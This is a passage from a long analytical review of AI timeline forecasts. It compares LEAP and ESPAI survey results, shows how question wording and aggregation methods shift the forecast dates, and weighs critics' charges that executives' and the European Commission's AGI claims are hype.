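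| Level AI reaches by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards (7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts give roughly a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity within fourteen years. Members of the public give noticeably more conservative forecasts.

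The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. Their average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The average among members of the public barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Because the same people answered twice, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The rise was modest, with about three-quarters of participants staying within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% going up by more than a level and 11% coming down by more than a level. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the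 decade" to "technology of the century".

Levels 9 and 10 are the closest LEAP comes to a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Experts on average gave them a combined 35% chance by 2040. This is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, partly because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. The bar is also a little lower than it sounds, since the 2025 paper's examples for this level included the printing press. Some panellists may also think, as Karnofsky did, that AI could transform science and the economy while still lacking many ordinary human abilities.

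### The reasons they give

Experts who expect slow change write mostly about obstacles outside AI. Gizmodo quoted one who thought radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and that even surprisingly fast advances in AI would run into unforeseen barriers. The expert adapted an old saying: "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it." Another thought the economy might contain thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that would become visible only once everything around them had sped up enormously.

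This second argument is a good one. If AI makes one stage of a process a hundred times faster, the other stages soon determine the total time. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI cuts four of those years to almost nothing, development still takes about six years. In the tenth wave, forecasters made a related point about tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. They blamed poverty and weak health systems for many of the deaths and doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term.

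But these are mainly reasons to expect slow effects, and they say less about when the capabilities will exist. A shortage of clinics doesn't stop a company from building a system that outperforms doctors at paperwork and diagnosis. Bottlenecks would delay AGI itself only if AI developers ran into them too, for instance because they needed data from slow experiments or from years of work inside ordinary firms. That possibility is closer to Tadepalli's point about getting from AI research to everything else.

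The main mechanism proposed for fast progress, and the one Amodei and Kokotajlo rely on, is that AI will improve its own development and set off an explosion in capabilities. Some experts believe this will happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of its survey around that belief. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents that wave. Some questions asked what would happen to technology companies, including their valuations, hiring and building of data centres. These are weak indicators of whether AI is improving its own development, because a company's valuation can rise on enthusiasm alone and it can cut hiring for many reasons.

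Other panellists think AI already has dangerous capabilities. In the ninth wave, some of those who expected an early government restriction on an AI release cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Sceptics of the companies could interpret the decision as publicity, so it is unlikely to change many minds unless people can also see what the model does.

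### How much of this is about superintelligence

None of these forecasts gives a date for superintelligence, which is a higher standard than LEAP's AGI. But a superintelligent system that was affordable and on sale would also meet LEAP's definition of AGI, so anyone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 can't consistently give such a system a higher chance by then. This limit doesn't apply to a superintelligence that a company doesn't release, and the *AI 2027* scenario describes much of the most important progress happening in unreleased systems.

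The rapid-progress scenario comes closer. The ninth wave describes it as AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The eighth wave asked when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive, but the institute's published highlights from that wave don't include the answers. For many questions in the ninth and tenth waves, panellists assumed rapid progress and estimated its consequences. Their estimates show that people can disagree about the effects of very capable AI even if it arrives early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Anthropic staff's answers to their own survey implied US growth of 17.1% as early as 2030.

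Experts give an 11% chance that AI will reach level 10 on the Richter scale by 2040, which would be about as momentous as most descriptions of superintelligence. But the scale measures consequences, and people who agree about the technology could still disagree about its effects. LEAP's questions on mathematics, coding and the length of tasks AI can complete all concern lesser milestones. They are useful mainly because they resolve soon enough for others to check the forecasts.

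LEAP did not ask its members for a new AGI date in its tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results. Its timeline therefore predates METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which led Patel and others to bring their own dates forward. Many LEAP members may have done the same, but the panel has published no newer timeline to show by how much.

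## Surveys of AI researchers, and how wording moves the dates

LEAP began in 2025, so evidence of how expert opinion changed before then comes from older panels and surveys. Their forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. Within the same survey, different wordings of what looks like the same question have also produced dates decades apart.

### Early panels and polls

In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's members were mostly sceptical that machines would improve themselves so quickly that people lost control of them. They gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score their judgement.

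The 2016 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that convenes a new panel every few years, asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. It found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. That finding was about near-term danger, so someone who agreed with it could still have expected AGI by 2040. The 2021 panel discussed the prospects for more general AI and described some early steps towards it, but again gave no date.

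*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 170 people answered, and many had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers. The poll's dates are similar to LEAP's middle date of 2050, but this is partly a coincidence, because the poll defined HLMI by a much easier standard than later surveys did.

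For its 2025 report, an AAAI panel asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, and 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Their answers don't directly show when they expect AGI, because a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea soon. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous. Letting models think for longer before they answer, one of the four sources of progress that Todd lists, was still fairly new when the panel asked, so one respondent might have counted it as a current approach and another as a departure from scaling.

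### Four rounds of the same survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the best record of how researchers' dates have changed, because AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has kept almost all of the questions the same since 2016. The group sends the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of machines that can do every task (HLMI), and the year by which it does so for machines that can do every occupation.

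| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed in the six years to the 2022 survey, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059 and later gave it as 2060.) The 2022 survey was finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey took place almost a year after, so the obvious explanation is that researchers had seen AI do things they hadn't expected. Some of the change could also come from the sample, which AI Impacts drew from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. But the forecasts for most of the narrower tasks in both surveys moved earlier too.

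AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in December 2024 but didn't post the results until September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers answered, according to Todd, and the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. These answers can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. When *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviewed the field in April 2026, the most recent large survey it could cite was from 2023.

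ESPAI's questions also come closer than LEAP's to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 282 researchers were asked to assume HLMI would exist and to estimate the chance that machines would then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, less than a year separates the first superhuman coder from superintelligence. The survey's wording is also loose, because a machine that was only vastly cheaper than people would count as vastly better.

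In 2023, another 299 researchers judged the argument behind the shortest timelines, which is that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these researchers, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chances about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

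In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it seems that machines able to do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. The gap surprised Grace and colleagues too.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so no individual contradicted themselves. It assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

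*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the medians of the answers people typed in. The gap already appears there, so the survey's method for combining answers didn't create it either. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a certain chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years.

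| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The survey counts an occupation as automatable once "machines could be built" that would do the work better than people and at lower cost, whether or not anyone builds them. This definition doesn't support the common explanation that the occupations question is about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives that explanation, describing full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may still have pictured a world in which nobody has a job, since the phrase "full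 automation of labor" suggests one. If so, they misread the question, and 2116 is too late as an estimate of when the technology will be possible.

The two questions also differ in their assumptions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they answered about tasks, but not when they answered about occupations. Someone worried about war or economic collapse would therefore reasonably give a later date for occupations, but the worry would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. The median chance respondents gave for automation within twenty years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Even if a disruption ruled automation out completely, respondents would have to put the chance of science continuing undisrupted at only about 7% (0.02 ÷ 0.30) to get from 30% to 2%, and hardly any can have believed that.

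Another possibility is that a job is more than a list of tasks. A surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and take responsibility for the result. This is a fair point about how people use the words, but noticing and deciding are also tasks, and the question covered "every task".

The explanation that fits best is that the two wordings bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, like the items in an AI benchmark. The occupations group also answered questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, just before the general question. Someone who has been thinking about surgeons will look for the job that is hardest to automate, and may decide that one or two jobs never will be. Consistent with this, Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the forecasts for occupations cluster near zero and near certainty, while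 the forecasts for tasks are more evenly spread. A few people in the occupations group entered such large numbers that the average time until a 10% chance is 508,000 years.

This is still a guess about what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts could test it by asking half of the group the general question before any question about particular jobs. If the gap shrank a lot, the order of the questions would explain much of it.

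Adamczewski also found that the tasks date has been reported far more widely than the occupations date. People who have seen only "2047" have therefore seen the earlier of two dates that the survey paper presents as equally important.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The table of raw answers shows another large effect of wording. Researchers asked to name a year for an even chance of HLMI typically said twenty years, or 2043. Those given the years and asked for the probability of the same event typically put it at only 30% after twenty years and 50% after forty, or 2063.

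The same thing happens with less exotic milestones. When respondents were asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When others were asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was later than about 85% of their answers. Adamczewski notes that asking about fixed years tends to produce later predictions throughout the survey.

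LEAP used the format that produces earlier dates in ESPAI, asking its panellists for the years by which they thought AGI had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. If the format affected them in the same way, they would have looked more sceptical had the institute instead asked for the chance of AGI by 2040 and by 2050. The format therefore wouldn't explain why some people find LEAP's dates too late.

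### Turning the answers into one curve

The headline date of 2047 is not an answer that anybody gave. AI Impacts produces it from the raw answers in three steps.

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to these points, showing how the respondent's probability rises from year to year. The curve comes from a family called the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers. AI Impacts chooses them to minimise

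(p₁ − f₁)² + (p₂ − f₂)² + (p₃ − f₃)²

where each p is a probability the respondent gave, or was given, for some year, and each f is the height of the fitted curve in that year. It then averages the heights of everyone's curves, year by year, and reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. When the fit is bad, it tends to match two of the points closely and miss the third, which is always the low or the high one. In Adamczewski's example, a respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. That changes the odds from 9 to 1 to thousands to 1, yet the method counts it as a small error because the squared gap between 0.90 and 0.9998 is only about 0.01. Adamczewski recommends a more flexible curve that goes through all three points. The change barely affects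 the combined forecast, because errors in individual curves mostly cancel out when the curves are averaged.

The way the curves are averaged matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. The two highest answers raise the mean, but the median would be the same if they had been 11% and 12%. For later years, when most people are nearly certain and a few still say never, those few lower the mean. Using the mean instead of the median therefore makes the 20% date earlier and the 80% date later, so the group looks less certain.

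Neither is clearly right. The mean is insensitive to how extreme a low forecast is. Replacing 1% with 0.1% hardly changes it, although the second forecast is ten times lower. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which changes more. Combining 1% with 10% this way gives 3.2%, and combining 0.1% with 10% gives 1.0%. But many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 in a given year that a single curve would determine the whole group's result. Adamczewski chose the median, mainly for convenience, and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

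Combining the two questions, with these other changes, gives the last row of this table.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski gives 2110 as the middle date for occupations, slightly earlier than the 2116 that AI Impacts published. The combined forecast reaches 80% before either of the separate ones does. This comes from using the median, since mixing the two groups could not produce it. The combined middle date of 2073 falls between the answers of two groups who seem to have understood the question differently, so it is hard to say which event the date refers to.

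The spread of opinion is more reliable than any single date. In 2023, a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The second group's views were not very far from those of the more cautious executives, which the first group considered almost certainly wrong.

### What LEAP's experts said about 2030

More recently, wording changed the meaning of a result from LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists predicted how the panel would vote in 2030, but the first report presented their answers as probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal persuaded the institute to correct it.

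In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will pick the rapid scenario as the closest match and 28% will pick the slow one. The forum post *Introducing LEAP* now uses this wording too.

If a panellist gives rapid progress a probability of p, expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share b to choose it if it doesn't, the best estimate of the share is

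pa + (1 − p)b

Two experts can give almost the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. One might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. This expert should answer 8% + 13.5% = 21.5%. The other might give it a 30% chance, but expect the panel to be slower to recognise it, with 60% choosing it if it happens and 7% if it doesn't. This expert should answer 18% + 4.9% = 22.9%.

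We can't use the formula to work out from the published average how likely the panellists thought rapid progress was, because nobody asked them for a and b. An answer of 23% would imply a 12% chance of rapid progress under the first expert's expectations about the panel, and a 30% chance under the second's.

Which answer is best also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP uses squared errors, so experts do best by giving the weighted average above. If it had used absolute errors, the first expert would have done best by answering 15%, the share expected in the likelier case. Probably few panellists worked this out during a long survey.

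The institute asked in this way to have a definite result to score forecasts against, which is also why it will settle the AGI question by vote. Ezra Karger, LEAP's principal investigator, added that a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this and suggested asking for the probability directly, then asking how the panel would vote in each case. That would give p, a and b separately, and the institute could still score the forecasts of the vote.

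Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario involved too much progress to be called slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032.

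One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" includes outcomes beyond either end of the scale, so a panellist who expected AI to stall should predict votes for "slow". The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply addresses the question's logic but not its possible influence on people. Calling a world with working household robots "slow" may make fast progress seem more normal, and a panellist who expects little progress cannot show it. The 28% therefore covers everything from a complete halt to the scenario as written.

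### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

In 2023, about 85% of the researchers who received an ESPAI invitation didn't take part. If those who worry about powerful AI are more likely to respond, the survey could make an unusual opinion look common.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Everyone was offered $50, which should attract people with no special interest in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The response rate was also reasonable, since an analysis of 199 surveys suggested a rate of around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

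AI Impacts' best evidence against bias concerns the danger from AI. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. This is strong evidence against the idea that worried researchers produced that figure, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased.

The evidence on dates is thinner and suggests a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI earlier. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a date slightly earlier than 2047. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the usual rate. These differences matter little compared with the 69-year gap between two wordings.

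A more serious objection is that AI researchers may have no skill at this kind of forecasting. Training neural networks gives them little practice in predicting when other people will train much better ones, and they rarely find out how their long-range guesses turned out. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey, roughly a third of the time LEAP's median expert spends on five or six questions.

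AI Impacts largely accepts this. It sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that the question is still worth asking because every AI policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey, but a weaker reason to prefer its dates to those of an executive or an economist, who are also making well-informed guesses.

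The effects of wording are evidence about researchers' forecasting skill. A person with a well-founded estimate of when machines could do all human work would give roughly the same date whether asked about tasks or jobs, years or probabilities. Researchers' answers move by decades, so many of them probably make up an estimate on the spot. Wording affects other people's forecasts too. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the survey asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. A LEAP report author has said that very small probabilities are a special problem, and that the institute is testing how sensitive its panel's answers are to wording.

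Changes in ESPAI's dates are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because any bias from the wording should affect each round similarly. The thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is therefore better evidence that AI's progress surprised researchers than the 2047 date is evidence of when HLMI will arrive. AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks. Researchers expected AI to do many of these within a few years, so we can check how accurate those forecasts were.

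## The critics' case that the claims are unscientific hype

Unlike most AI researchers who answer surveys, the executives are selling a product. Critics object most when governments repeat the executives' predicted dates as if they were findings. The example they cite most often comes from the European Union.

### A sentence in a budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wanted the EU's next long-term budget to be less rigid. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), she complained that it allocates 90% of the money at the start. She gave AI as one example of how quickly such plans go out of date. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to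 happen already next year."

Her argument depended only on forecasts having changed a great deal, so a date of 2035 would have supported it just as well.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence. The Commission replied after about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal.

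At least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT, which suggests that someone found a source by asking a chatbot, possibly only after the ICCL's request arrived. The ICCL complained about this to the European Ombudsman. A Commission spokesperson said that staff use AI under human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract her statement, check companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within a week. They work in fields from computer science to psychology and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission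 to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. The signatories describe the executives' claims as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof" in the letter's opening, which a Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces.

When the letter describes the Commission's sources, it names the three executives but leaves out Bengio, the only one of the four who doesn't run a company selling AI or the chips it needs. This makes the sources look more one-sided than they were.

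The demand for formal proof is also too strict, because nobody can prove a forecast. It is fairer to expect a forecaster to define the event, give a probability and explain the reasons. The speech doesn't meet that standard either. "Next year" was the early end of Anthropic's own forecast at the time, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about two decades later.

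A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That claim is weaker than what von der Leyen told her audience in May, but it is well supported, since the researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

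Another Commission speech about AI also had a weak source. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, claimed that AI increases patents, but Science|Business found that the *Nature* article the Commission cited in support didn't mention AI's effect on patents.

### Claims too vague to fail

Von der Leyen's claim that AI was "approaching" human reasoning is hard to disprove. AI systems in 2025 could solve problems that defeat most adults but failed at others that children find easy, so anyone could either assert or deny it. Some of the coverage also overstated her claim. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, treats it as a statement about superintelligence, a word she hadn't used.

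Some critics object to the term "AI" itself. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that it is a marketing label for quite different technologies, so success in one makes the rest seem more credible. Guest, Suarez and colleagues make a similar complaint about "generative AI" in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*. They compare universities' acceptance of the AI industry's language with their earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' thinking.

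The objection applies to some executives much more than others. When Altman called superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days", he didn't say how to test for it or set a deadline. Amodei has described what his "powerful AI" could do and roughly when he expects it, so people can check whether he was right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors went further and published probabilities for defined milestones.

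In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics of language models, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. He listed five tasks to settle it, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and explaining what is happening in a film. Musk didn't take the bet. Few other critics have been as specific, and a claim that AGI is merely "nowhere near" is as hard to refute as von der Leyen's was.

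### The argument from financial interest

Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, signed the letter. Their *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) repeats the letter's central charge that the executives' claims are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives". OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals need enormous sums for computing power, and investors will pay more for a company that may be two years from AGI than for one that sells a useful office tool.

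This is a good reason to discount what executives say, and a little arithmetic shows how far the discount can go. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. You expect an executive to announce that it is coming 90% of the time if it really is, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because the announcement attracts money either way. Hearing the announcement should then raise your estimate to

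0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

If you think the executive would say AGI is coming whether or not it is, your estimate stays at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if you think executives are less likely to say this when AGI is coming than when it isn't. A motive to exaggerate can make their testimony worthless, but can't make it evidence that AGI isn't coming.

A disinterested expert should count for more. If a scientist would make the same announcement 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise your estimate that it was true from 20% to 60%.

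Some people who take superintelligence seriously have no financial stake in the companies, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023. Combs reports that in October 2025 Hinton signed a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political activist Steve Bannon. The petition is poor evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because someone can want to ban a technology that is forty years away, and being famous doesn't qualify someone to forecast it. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knew how to make a sensible one.

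The letter's signatories mention ideology as well as profit, which would let them discount independent scientists who have spent years warning about AI. But critics have commitments too, so excluding everyone with strong prior views would leave very few people to consult on either side. It makes more sense to ask what each person has seen and whether others can check it.

Critics also disagree about whether the executives believe what they say. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has come to think that sincere belief explains much of the companies' worst behaviour. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he says OpenAI's interest in a stock-market listing may play a part, but he thinks commitment to futurist ideas is the stronger influence. The high expectations in Anthropic's survey of its own staff fit his account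 better than the view that the claims are marketing. If Newport is right, the executives are sincere, but they could still be badly mistaken, and they may be harder to correct than if they were exaggerating to sell a product.

### What success at mathematics shows

Companies often cite test scores and solutions to famous problems as signs that their models can reason. Critics reply that a model can excel at a narrow kind of problem without having any general ability. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks handle cases similar to their training examples well but handle unfamiliar cases unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues, who think AGI is measurable, accept part of this criticism and score each of a model's abilities separately.

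In June 2026 sixteen mathematicians and other scholars applied the criticism to mathematics, the field in which AI was improving most visibly. Their *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration covers credit, peer review and military uses of AI, and its advice to governments includes a section titled "Don't believe the hype". It says that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It objects to companies announcing results in press releases, on a timetable set by the market, and presenting success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning.

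In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author, describes the main labs as being in "a competition to the death" and using mathematics to attract investment. In Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, Jim Portegies, who convened the group, objects that companies like to suggest that a model which can solve mathematical problems can solve anything, and that AGI is therefore close.

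The declaration also explains why mathematics might be a special case. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so developers can generate vast numbers of problems and reward a model for every correct answer. They can't get such easy and reliable feedback on most other kinds of thinking, such as a legal strategy or a theory of inflation.

Alper and colleagues were describing AI as of May 2026. Within months, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so anyone who took "don't believe the hype" to mean that AI was bad at mathematics has been proved wrong. The objection to generalising from mathematics still holds, and it has become more important because more impressive proofs make the inference more tempting.

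But the authors' explanation also supports the other side's case. If AI improves fastest where computers can check the answers, it should improve quickly at programming and at parts of AI research, where a developer can run the code or train a small model to see whether it works. That is enough for the first step of Patel's argument, which doesn't require mathematical ability to carry over to law or medicine.

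Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* reports that *Nature* supported the declaration in an editorial. Some mathematicians thought it didn't go far enough, while others thought the field should embrace AI.

### Whether anyone knows how to build it

Newport's objection to predictions of superintelligence is more basic: "We have no idea how to create such machines." He adds that nobody knows whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks building them will require many major technical innovations, and making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that AI will find the missing ideas itself as a trope that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. In his view, it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without dealing with the technical details.

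Newport is right that nobody has published a design for superintelligence, but this matters less if developers can build it without one. They have repeatedly trained larger models and found abilities that they had not planned in detail, and people who expect superintelligence soon think this will continue. In the AAAI panel's survey, many researchers shared Newport's doubts about scale.

Being old doesn't make the idea of self-improving AI wrong. When the mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965, nobody could test it because no computer could write a useful program. There is now evidence about how much AI contributes to its own development, but Newport doesn't discuss it in his essay.

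"Many innovations away" also can't be converted into years without an estimate of how fast innovations arrive. At one breakthrough every two years, human researchers would need twenty years to make ten, but only four if AI made research five times as fast. Newport needs a reason to think that AI won't help much with the hardest breakthroughs. The best one is probably that they depend on research taste, which is difficult to reward automatically.

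### Present harms and public money

AI was already harming people when Shrishak and the other signatories wrote to von der Leyen. In its press release, reposted by a forum user as *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement*, the ICCL lists discrimination, invasions of privacy, and psychological and environmental damage. It accuses von der Leyen of failing to deal with these harms and instead promoting hype that serves the companies.

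Bender had made this argument two years earlier. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited research by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded that the letter steered debate towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds" (quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

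The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this sort of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against distraction among the public. It is weaker evidence against distraction among legislators, who have limited time and staff and might postpone a law on hiring software to hold hearings on superintelligence.

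Newport thinks the pursuit of superintelligence is already causing harm. His example is a set of hacking attacks in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He blames OpenAI for removing restrictions from its AI agents so that they would do well on a hacking test, which the company saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. If he is right, regulators who restrain this pursuit would also reduce present harms, whether or not superintelligence can be reached.

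Shrishak and Birhane also argue that taxpayers are paying for the speculation. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They object to an "AI first" policy that encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. The costs they list include:

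| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
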